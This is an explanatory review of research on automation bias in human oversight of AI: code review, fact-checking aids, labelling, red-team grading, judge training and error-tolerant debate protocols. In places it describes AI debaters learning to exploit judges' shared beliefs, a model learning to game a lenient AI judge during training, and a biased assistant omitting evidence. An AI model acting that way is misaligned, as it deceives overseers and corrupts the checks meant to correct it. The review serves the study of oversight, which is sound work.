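In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review short programs with planted problems. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4, now an old model), and some from a supposedly automated review that listed every planted problem. Each of the three conditions had 24 reviews.

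Developers given ChatGPT's reviews kept an average of 7.1 of the 8.8 issues it had raised. They found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems, the same as developers working from scratch, although ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42 percent on average. They focused on the places ChatGPT had pointed to, and across all 24 reviews they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working from scratch.

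If developers had found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, as they did of all problems when working alone, they would have ended up with about

0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.71

of the total. This rough figure suggests that ChatGPT's list discouraged them from looking elsewhere. But the problems it missed may have been harder for people as well, and the sample was small. The margin of error in the researchers' model is wide enough for ChatGPT's review to have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem.

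The study is less informative about false criticism. Two outside developers rated ChatGPT's extra issues as less serious than the planted ones, but those ratings do not show whether the extra issues were real. Starting from an automated review did not save significant time, even when the review was complete, partly because developers still had to check its comments against the code. They doubted the tool enough to check those comments, but seem to have made less effort to look for issues it had missed.

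A much larger survey, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same pattern. It covered 2,590 developers at a large software company, though not everyone answered every question. Of those who had seen AI comments on code they were reviewing, 89 percent said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. But 54 percent of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 percent said that at least half the time they worried their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. The survey recorded developers' impressions and did not count errors. One interviewee described colleagues introducing problems by changing correct code because an AI comment looked plausible.

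Newman and colleagues also found a hint of belief in machine neutrality. Thirty-one percent of developers agreed that authors now take criticism of their code less personally, while 12 percent disagreed. One interviewee imagined telling an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". But authors may simply care less about code that an AI wrote for them, and the researchers did not test whether people check criticism less when it seems impersonal.

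*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to test the effect of labeling code as AI-generated. Some developers saw a notice that a fictional AI tool had generated certain passages, while others saw the same passages without the notice. Developers who saw the notice spent more time on the code and scrutinized it no less. This counts against the third link in the chain for AI-written code, but a label on the critic could have a different effect.

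### Showing raters the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including joint first author Sophie Bridgers, studied which parts of an AI's output help people check facts. Before the results were in, Bridgers (2024) had written in *Scalable Oversight* that the goal was for raters neither to hand their decisions over to the AI nor to ignore it.

The researchers recruited raters online to judge whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and counted how many of the rest agreed with the most common verdict.

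Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The table gives some of the results for the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
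| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without assistance |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Seeing everything helped raters when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The verdict and confidence score without reasoning also misled them. With only the search results and quotations, raters did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The opposing cases neither helped nor hurt raters, who may have ignored them.

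By the measures used for Recchia and colleagues' experiments, raters with the quotations corrected 64 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly disagreed with 21 percent of its correct verdicts. The ratio of the first rate to the second was about 3.1. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these sentences, so a ratio above 1.5 was enough for raters to be more accurate than if they had copied its verdicts. Across all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, they would have needed a ratio above 7.1.

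Jain and colleagues accordingly used the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of human raters when it wasn't. Accuracy was 89.3 percent with unassisted raters and 91.3 percent with raters who saw the quotations. But the unassisted ratings came from the study's first wave and the assisted ones from a later wave, so practice may explain some of the gain. By the last wave, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped raters on the uncertain cases, and the full output made them significantly worse.

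The researchers had warned raters that the assistant's information could be misleading and its verdicts wrong, but many still relied on it too much. The study doesn't report whether the raters thought the assistant was neutral.

Hiding the verdict also leaves the AI to choose which quotations people see. Like the adviser in the lease example, a biased assistant could leave out evidence for the other answer. Jain and colleagues had trained their assistant to find reputable evidence, so their experiment did not test this risk.

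### Checking a critique or taking its word

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish treating a critique as a claim to verify from treating it as testimony, which a judge might summarise or believe without checking. All their judges were language models, so the study can't show how often people do either.

A stronger model gave and defended an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In some conditions, a critic also argued for or against the answer. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly by helping the judge recognise wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two.

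Elasky and colleagues, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. In the successful case, a program had to arrange n points in a branching tree so that the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a given total, s. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program ruled out only totals smaller than n, so it would accept an impossible request for a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples and approved the program. When a critic was added, the judge recalculated the minimum, tried n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

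In the unsuccessful case, the critic pointed out that another program failed when n was 0. The judge produced a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, but the program contained no such rule. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Elasky and colleagues measured how often judges who reached correct verdicts had done their own checking. The rate was at least 91 percent in the three successful pairings when a critic was present. For gpt-oss-20B, the judge in one of the unsuccessful pairings, it fell from 82 percent when only the answer's author argued to 31 percent when a critic also took part. The critics in the unsuccessful pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising correct answers, so five pairings can't show how much the lack of checking mattered.

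Researchers could apply the same distinction to people by recording whether a reviewer runs the critic's counterexample or opens the line it cites. A reviewer who believes the critic is neutral may rely on its testimony alone, but so may one who only thinks it is competent.

### When people label text beside an AI's label

Many judgments in AI development are labels, such as "harmful" or "helpful", and often have no agreed right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested how much people's labels change when they see an AI's. Their 410 annotators assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw an AI's suggested labels.

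In the main experiment, five annotators labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, these majorities chose 40 percent of the labels it had suggested. When they could, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The heading was "Suggested tags" in one version and "Suggested tags from AI" in another. Annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful in both, so disclosing the source seems to have made little difference. But annotators may have guessed that the unattributed suggestions also came from an AI, and no group saw suggestions attributed to a person.

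These labels had no answer key, unlike the emissions figures in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, so some of the changes may have been improvements. But the suggestions clearly changed the results. A majority of annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts when working unaided and to 19 when they saw the suggestions. All five annotators agreed with 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and with 38 percent when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. A researcher who saw only the assisted labels might mistake this shared influence for independent agreement.

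The suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Its average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The same could happen when a developer tests an automated red-team grader against people who can see its verdicts.

A tiny study of academic reviewing suggests that a shared critique can also make opinions more uniform. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One participant who consulted the paper itself worried that the critique might be biased.

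### Ruling on a red-team result

A red-team ruling can begin with a rubric, a written standard for what counts as a success. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic had a language model write rubrics by listing the main topics in answers from a model without safeguards. They combined the lists from five such answers and calculated the average number of rubric topics, α, that an unguarded answer covered. A response counted as a successful attack if it covered at least

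max(2, α/4 rounded up)

topics. If unguarded answers covered 12 topics on average, three were enough. A later protocol, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), required at least half of the unguarded model's score. If that score were just the number of topics covered, a response covering four of 12 would succeed under the first standard and fail under the second.

An automated grader then applies the rubric, sometimes in stages. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer picked out possible successes, and five models from different companies graded them again. A result counted only if at least four of the five classified the response as genuinely harmful. Suppose each model labels a harmless response harmful 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. At least four would mislabel the same harmless response only 0.7 percent of the time.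 But if each identifies a harmful response 80 percent of the time, the panel would confirm only 74 percent of the real successes. If the models all apply too broad or too narrow a definition of "harmful", their errors won't be independent and the panel will offer less protection.

People can check an automated grader by scoring some of the responses themselves. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people scored 100 responses, and the grader reported success slightly more often than either of them. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that such a check is convincing only if the people can't see the grader's scores. *CART* (2026) describes an audit in which a second model has to evaluate a case "independently", but the same prompt includes the first model's verdict. The verdict could easily influence a person in that position before they looked at the evidence.

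A human adjudicator may also have to settle a dispute. In the DEF CON contest, for example, the panel could check a report against its log of what the model had produced. If the panel had also received an automated verdict, it might have thought a quick look at the log was enough.

Belief in machine neutrality could be especially influential in red-team disputes, where both sides may have something to gain. The red-teamer may want credit or a bounty, and the developer may want its safeguards to look strong. Lu and colleagues found that an AI seemed less biased than people who had an obvious side. An automated grader can therefore seem like the only impartial party, even if the developer chose its rubric and threshold.

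Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether seeing an automated verdict changes red-team adjudicators' rulings, or whether appeals correct any resulting mistakes. Researchers could give adjudicators the same logs with no verdict, a verdict labelled as an AI's, or the same verdict labelled as a colleague's. Including verdicts that were wrong in each direction would show whether adjudicators accepted failed attacks as successes, dismissed successful ones, or both. Recording how much of each log they read would show whether the AI label reduced checking.

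Appeals are likely to catch some mistakes more often than others. Red-teamers have a reason to challenge findings that were wrongly rejected, and developers those that were wrongly accepted. But when software runs the attacks and an automated grader wrongly rejects a successful one, there may be no red-teamer to appeal, and the adjudicator may never see the case.

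## Training judges to check AI arguments

An oversight team could help reviewers and judges decide how far to trust an AI by teaching them how people over-rely on machines, letting them practise with an AI that fails, holding them accountable for their verdicts, or making them think before they see the AI's advice. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but mostly on students, pilots and doctors using automated aids. None of the experiments below tried to change people's belief in machine neutrality.

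### Teaching people about over-reliance

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment with one- and two-person crews also compared three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, while others learned that they had to check every instruction. The rest also had to check every instruction, but they first learned about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them.

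Crews who could check the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, crews who had to check followed 3.31, and crews who had learned about the errors followed 2.59. Skitka reports that the last group did significantly better than both others. But each group had about 32 crews and the scores varied widely, so the gap between 2.59 and 3.31 could easily be due to chance. The order to check had no significant effect by itself, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction.

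None of the training reduced how many events crews missed when the aid gave no message. That is a bad sign for oversight, because a judge who has learned to check what an AI writes may still not think about what it left out.

Much longer training doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

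Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm on the three cases without them, they must have lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger for doctors who read the bad advice.

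The course may still have helped. Every doctor had taken it, so nobody knows how untrained doctors would have done. The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of good recommendations rather than the harm of bad ones.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, but getting people to follow a third fewer wrong instructions would still be useful.

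### Practising with an aid that fails

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus first-hand experience of an automated aid's failures. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and analysed results for 23 of them. The aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, it worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of ten faults for the other half. The experimenter gave students feedback on which faults they had detected.

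In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with misses. The groups were tiny (about 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the gap is large enough to take seriously. By the second miss the warned group had nearly caught up, with 22 percent failing to notice, so they seem to have learned from one real failure what they hadn't learned from the warning.

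The practice didn't reduce the other kind of error, which is following a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one, 74 percent of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from the two groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite result in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

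People therefore seem to learn that one function of a machine is unreliable and keep trusting its other functions. A judge who has practised only on invented quotations may learn to check quotations but still not look for omissions, such as the missing fourth clause in the lease example.

On earlier faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had checked 49 percent. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong and still drew the wrong conclusion, much like the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues.

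After an afternoon of training spent finding flaws, judges might also start rejecting good arguments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing an aid's failures affects people more strongly than experiencing its successes.

### The EU's awareness requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to provide them in a way that lets human overseers remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency called automation bias. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It wouldn't normally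 protect the judgments discussed here, since people who rate a model's answers during its development are not overseeing a high-risk product.

Skitka's experiment gives a rough idea of how much awareness helps. Crews who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still followed 43 percent of them and missed as many unannounced events as other crews. Even this limited improvement took an explanation and an order to check. A supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement by adding a line to the manual, which would be closer to the warning that didn't help most of Bahner and colleagues' students. Article 14 also requires suppliers to enable overseers to interpret and override the output, which may well help more than awareness.

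### Making judges answer for their verdicts

People might check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reports that accountability reduced both kinds of automation error in an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000.

The effect didn't carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. Perhaps a reminder of accountability adds little for pilots, who are already responsible for passengers' lives, but more for students earning course credit. If so, contractors paid to rate chatbot answers are probably more like the students.

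Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and don't know the audience they will answer to. A judge who knows that the reviewer trusts the company's model can easily defend any mistake by saying they relied on the model. Oversight teams should therefore tell judges in advance that someone will ask for their reasons, but not reveal what that person thinks of the AI.

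Wilkins also ran a small experiment in which 40 people played a game with an automated partner. Those who expected an interview afterwards differed from the others in their scores and in the amount of resources they shared with the partner. But Wilkins had told the others that nobody was collecting data, which gave them a good reason not to try hard.

### Making judges think first

Some researchers have instead intervened at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained an answer, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

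Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to interrupt the habit of accepting advice without thinking. Each of the 199 participants tried two designs, and the results show how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

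| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did far better on those questions. It did not significantly change overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72 percent with immediate suggestions and 67 percent with forced reflection. Forced reflection therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. These rough estimates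 show the same trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct answers that Recchia and colleagues' participants faced.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forced reflection mostly benefited people who enjoy demanding mental work, but that depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only those people became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Both groups improved at finding the ingredient to remove, by 21 points for those people and 17 for everyone else.

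The experiment took about 15 minutes and didn't test whether participants kept deciding first after the software stopped requiring it. Deciding first also doesn't help a judge who has no basis for an opinion. Recchia and colleagues' participants all recorded a probability before seeing the model's reasoning, but many still came to believe its wrong answers.

A June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, directed doctors' attention to particular cases. All 72 doctors had training in AI, and each could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the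 other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain, but the doctors may have achieved it by deferring to the traffic light. If they did, they would do no better than before whenever all the models made the same mistake. Randomly giving some doctors false green lights would show how much they were still checking for themselves.

### Irving and Askell's "superjudges"

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed that researchers could measure and improve people's ability to judge debates. Their model was the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year. Even brief training in probability improved forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped to find, train or assemble "superjudges" in a similar way.

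Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow a correction will reach better answers, while one who accepts flattering falsehoods will train the debaters to supply them. If so, debate may work only when judges are above some threshold of quality, and a modest improvement could move them past it. Irving and Askell acknowledge that this threshold is only an intuition.

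They are optimistic because developers have more freedom than most social scientists. A psychologist usually wants to know how ordinary people behave, so a sample of unusually careful people would be a problem. A developer just wants good verdicts, so they can train the judges or drop those who don't improve.

Irving and Askell suggest several possible tests for deciding which judges to drop, including comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges. If most judges believed machines were neutral, this comparison would remove the few who were properly suspicious. Comparing verdicts with known answers avoids this problem, but developers need judges most on questions where nobody knows the answer. The plan therefore depends on whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, which Irving and Askell list as an open question.

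Making judges more careful won't fix every failure either. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never realised the judge had misunderstood. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side.

Researchers have since tried parts of the plan. Rahman and colleagues picked their more thoughtful judges for the covid debates, Recchia and colleagues taught participants questioning tactics, and Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters improved over successive waves. But none of these studies randomly assigned judges to training or no training, so they can't show how much selection, teaching or practice helped. The UK institute AISI credits Irving and Askell for the list of problems in its research agenda and still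 treats basic questions as open, including whether raters do better with more time or after discussing their preferences.

### A proposed training session

The session proposed below is based on these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It would take about two hours and use 24 short AI-written arguments, half sound and half flawed. The flaws should be divided equally among false statements, bad reasoning and missing evidence, since practice with one kind of flaw may not help with another.

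1. Before starting, judges learn that a reviewer will ask them to explain some of their verdicts. They don't learn what the reviewer thinks of the AI.
2. For each argument, they read the question and write down their own answer, or that they have no idea.
3. They read the AI's argument, check it against a folder of source documents, and note what they checked.
4. They accept or reject the argument and immediately see whether they were right. If there was a flaw, they see where it was and how they could have found it.
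5. After every fourth argument, they read the same AI arguing just as confidently for the opposite answer.

Immediate feedback matters because, as the emissions experiment suggested, an AI's mistakes don't make people more careful if they never notice them.

The fifth step is the only one aimed at belief in machine neutrality. It lets judges see for themselves that an AI can write in an even-handed tone for whichever side it is assigned. This step might also make the AI seem less competent, so the trainers should ask judges separately about its neutrality and its competence.

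Each judge should get separate scores for flawed arguments caught and sound ones rejected. Suppose Ana catches 9 of the 12 flawed arguments but rejects 6 of the 12 sound ones, while Ben catches 5 and rejects 2. Both are right 15 times out of 24, but they need opposite advice. If they then judged an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, and caught and rejected arguments at the same rates, Ana would be right 51 percent of the time and Ben 81 percent. A longer block of work should therefore follow the session, with flaws about as rare as in the real job, so that judges don't learn to expect flaws in half of all arguments.

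The scores are precise enough for feedback but not for choosing superjudges. Someone who catches half of all flaws in the long run could easily score anywhere from 3 to 9 out of 12. Measuring that person's rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 96 flawed arguments.

A general warning would be much easier to give, but judges wouldn't practice finding flaws or learn when their suspicions are wrong. In Bahner and colleagues' study, most of the students who were warned still missed the aid's first failure. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that stronger warnings can simply make people harder to persuade.

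To test the session, researchers could randomly assign judges to it or to a two-hour lecture on automation bias. A week later, both groups would judge new arguments on unfamiliar subjects, some containing a type of flaw nobody had practised. About 70 judges per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement if judges' true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of about 15 points and each judge sees 12 flawed arguments.

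Labelling half of the test arguments as human-written would help explain any improvement, though it would take more judges. If the session makes people better at checking in general, they should catch more flaws under both labels. If it works by weakening a belief in machine neutrality, the improvement should be larger under the AI label.

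## Protocols that tolerate judges' errors

Even well-trained judges will accept some wrong answers. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) asks whether a debate could still reach safe conclusions if these mistakes are rare enough. The question came out of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a plan for using debate to show that an AI is safe. Systematic human error remained a weak point in that plan.

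### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In the theory of debate, one AI, called Alice, argues for a claim and another, called Bob, tries to refute it. The claim may rest on thousands of smaller questions, far too many for people to answer, so the debate narrows the dispute to a few of them. Irving's proposal allows for people getting some of those wrong:

1. Developers assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. Nobody needs to know which ones.
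2. Before the debate starts, Bob chooses which answers to overrule. These can cover no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
3. Whenever the debate reaches one of the chosen questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any other.
4. Developers accept Alice's claim only if it survives.

If the assumption is true, Bob's allowance is big enough to cover every mistake people make, so a false claim can't win because of those mistakes. But Bob can also overrule correct answers, so Alice will lose some debates about true claims.

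Suppose Alice claims that a software update is safe, and people could be asked any of 1,000 equally likely questions in the debate. If ε is 1 percent, Bob can reverse ten answers. If Alice's case needs a "yes" to each of three questions, Bob can reverse one of them and win even though the update is safe. Alice would do better to cite 21 tests of the update. People would check each result separately, and her claim would need a majority of passes. If the update passed all 21, Bob could turn ten passes into failures, but the claim would survive because the other 11 are still a majority.

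Now suppose the update is unsafe. It passed only eight of the 21 tests, but people misread five of the failures as passes, which gives Alice a majority of 13. Bob restores the five correct answers, and the claim fails.

When the update passes every test, the number of tests Alice needs, n, must satisfy

n − εN > n/2, or n > 2εN,

where N is the number of possible questions. Raising ε to 2 percent would mean 41 tests instead of 21, so a larger safety margin makes true claims more expensive to establish.

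The extra tests help only if people can be wrong about one without being wrong about the rest. If all 21 results came from the same faulty machine, people who trusted it could misjudge every one. Those errors would affect 2.1 percent of the questions, and Alice would still have a false majority after Bob corrected ten. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by someone who doesn't work on debate, describes a similar weakness in a related protocol called prover-estimator debate. That protocol's guarantee relies on a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, and its designers had already acknowledged that the protocol can't verify their independence.

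In practice, Bob couldn't list every answer to overrule, because there would be too many possible questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the claim. The software running the debate would ask Cliff whether to overrule each answer, and reset Cliff every time so that one decision couldn't influence the next. It would also test Cliff on random questions. In a sample of 5,000, a copy that kept to the 1 percent limit would overrule about 50 answers, and one that overruled twice as many would be easy to spot. Irving acknowledges that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

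The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but a real Bob can correct only the errors it finds. In the human debates that *Debate update* describes, dishonest debaters could often build an argument in which almost any step a judge checked was correct. If one step in 100 is wrong, checking ten at random will find it only 10 percent of the time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol in which Bob needs to know only which of Alice's answers the conclusion depends on most, not which are wrong. But finding the flawed step could still take far more computation than writing the argument did.

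### Questions that debaters choose

A 1 percent limit on judges' errors means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions that people normally face from those that trained debaters end up asking them, which could be very different.

Suppose people get 1 percent of ordinary questions wrong. One question in 100 is about whether a summary leaves out anything important, and people get half of those wrong. An AI trained to win debates could learn to build its arguments on summaries. If half the questions in its debates were of this kind, people would get about 25 percent of all the questions wrong, even if they were just as careful as before.

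Measuring Bob's allowance against ordinary questions would solve this problem. Mistakes about summaries affect only half a percent of ordinary questions, so Bob could correct them however often they came up. But he could also overrule correct answers on any subject that is rare enough, which would make true claims about it fail. Measuring the allowance against the debaters' own questions would prevent that, but an allowance of 1 percent would then be far too small.

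Developers can read the debates to find out what the debaters ask and whether training is pushing debates towards questions that people tend to get wrong. But Irving notes that developers may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

How easily a model learns to exploit a judge's weakness during training depends partly on how often it triggers that weakness by chance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built an AI judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around it. A model that already sometimes left out the box began to exploit this from step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model left out the box only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. If judges trust machines in general, any argument a model writes could benefit, so the model won't need to find such a specific weakness by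 chance.

### How large is ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that in some cases developers could compare ordinary judges' answers with better ones produced by a larger team with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

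Comparing judges with a better team would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but it could miss mistakes caused by a belief both groups share. If haste makes judges wrong on 2 percent of questions and trust in machines makes them wrong on another 4 percent, comparing them with a careful team that trusts machines just as much would reveal only the 2 percent caused by haste.

If developers raise ε, the rate of judge error a protocol is designed to tolerate, until progress stops, they learn the highest rate they can work with but not how often judges are wrong. If judges err on 4 percent of questions and progress stops when ε reaches 3 percent, developers would choose a value below 3 percent and the protocol's guarantee would not hold.

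Wei Dai also raised a problem that Irving's replies didn't address. A debate might be about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, with an oracle that can answer such questions for any program. The answers relevant to this one program are a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice could then win only by proving the claim without the oracle's help. The same could happen with human judges on a specialised scientific question. If there are a million possible questions, a 1 percent allowance lets Bob overrule the answers to 10,000 of them, which may be more questions than the entire subject contains.

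Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued that the theory needs a more realistic account of human error. Some causes produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation can produce mistakes that all point in the same direction. Irving's assumption allows for mistakes of the second kind only if they are rare.

### Would trust in machines break the assumption?

A belief in machine neutrality could affect how judges read every AI argument. That doesn't mean they would be wrong about every argument, since the belief does damage only when there is a flaw that they would otherwise have caught. If a share w of the answers put to judges are flawed and judges miss a share m of the flaws, they wrongly accept a fraction

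w × m

of all the answers. Suppose the belief raises m from 20 to 40 percent. If 5 percent of the answers are flawed, judges' errors rise from 1 percent to 2. If half are flawed, errors rise from 10 percent to 20. A low ε could therefore be realistic for judges who trust machines, as long as the machine is nearly always right. It would be hopeless in a debate that had narrowed to the points where Alice was most likely to be wrong.

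The effect of a judge's opinion of machines also depends on the question. It should make little difference to whether the judge thinks a quotation appears in a document, which is easy to look up, but it could make a large difference to whether the judge thinks a selection of quotations is complete. If questions about completeness are rare enough, Bob can overrule the judge's answers to all of them, and Alice has to find an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's impression that nothing is missing. But almost any argument from selected evidence raises the question of what it leaves out, so these questions may well be too common for Bob's allowance to cover.

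Irving's assumption is meant for errors whose location is unknown, and the post leaves other errors to other methods. If experiments showed that trust in machines makes judges overlook omissions, the location of those errors would be known. Developers would then probably do better to change how people judge completeness than to raise ε for every question.

### Juries

Another way to tolerate errors is to have several people judge the same argument and follow the majority. If five judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

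p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

If five judges are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If they share every error, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one judge.

Real juries probably fall in between. Suppose a shared belief misleads every judge on 20 percent of questions, and they make independent mistakes on the rest. To be right 70 percent of the time overall, each judge must be right on 87.5 percent of the remaining questions.

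| Number of judges | Independent errors | All misled on 20% of questions | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% | 70% |

Values in the middle column cannot exceed 80 percent, no matter how many judges developers hire. The panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment had the same problem when most members started with the same false belief.

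Training an AI against a jury could make this worse. It would favour arguments that exploit a belief the judges share, because these can win all five votes, while an argument that exploits one judge's quirk wins only one. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, for both the benefits and the vulnerabilities of juries. Researchers also write about judge hacking where the judge is an AI, as in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026).

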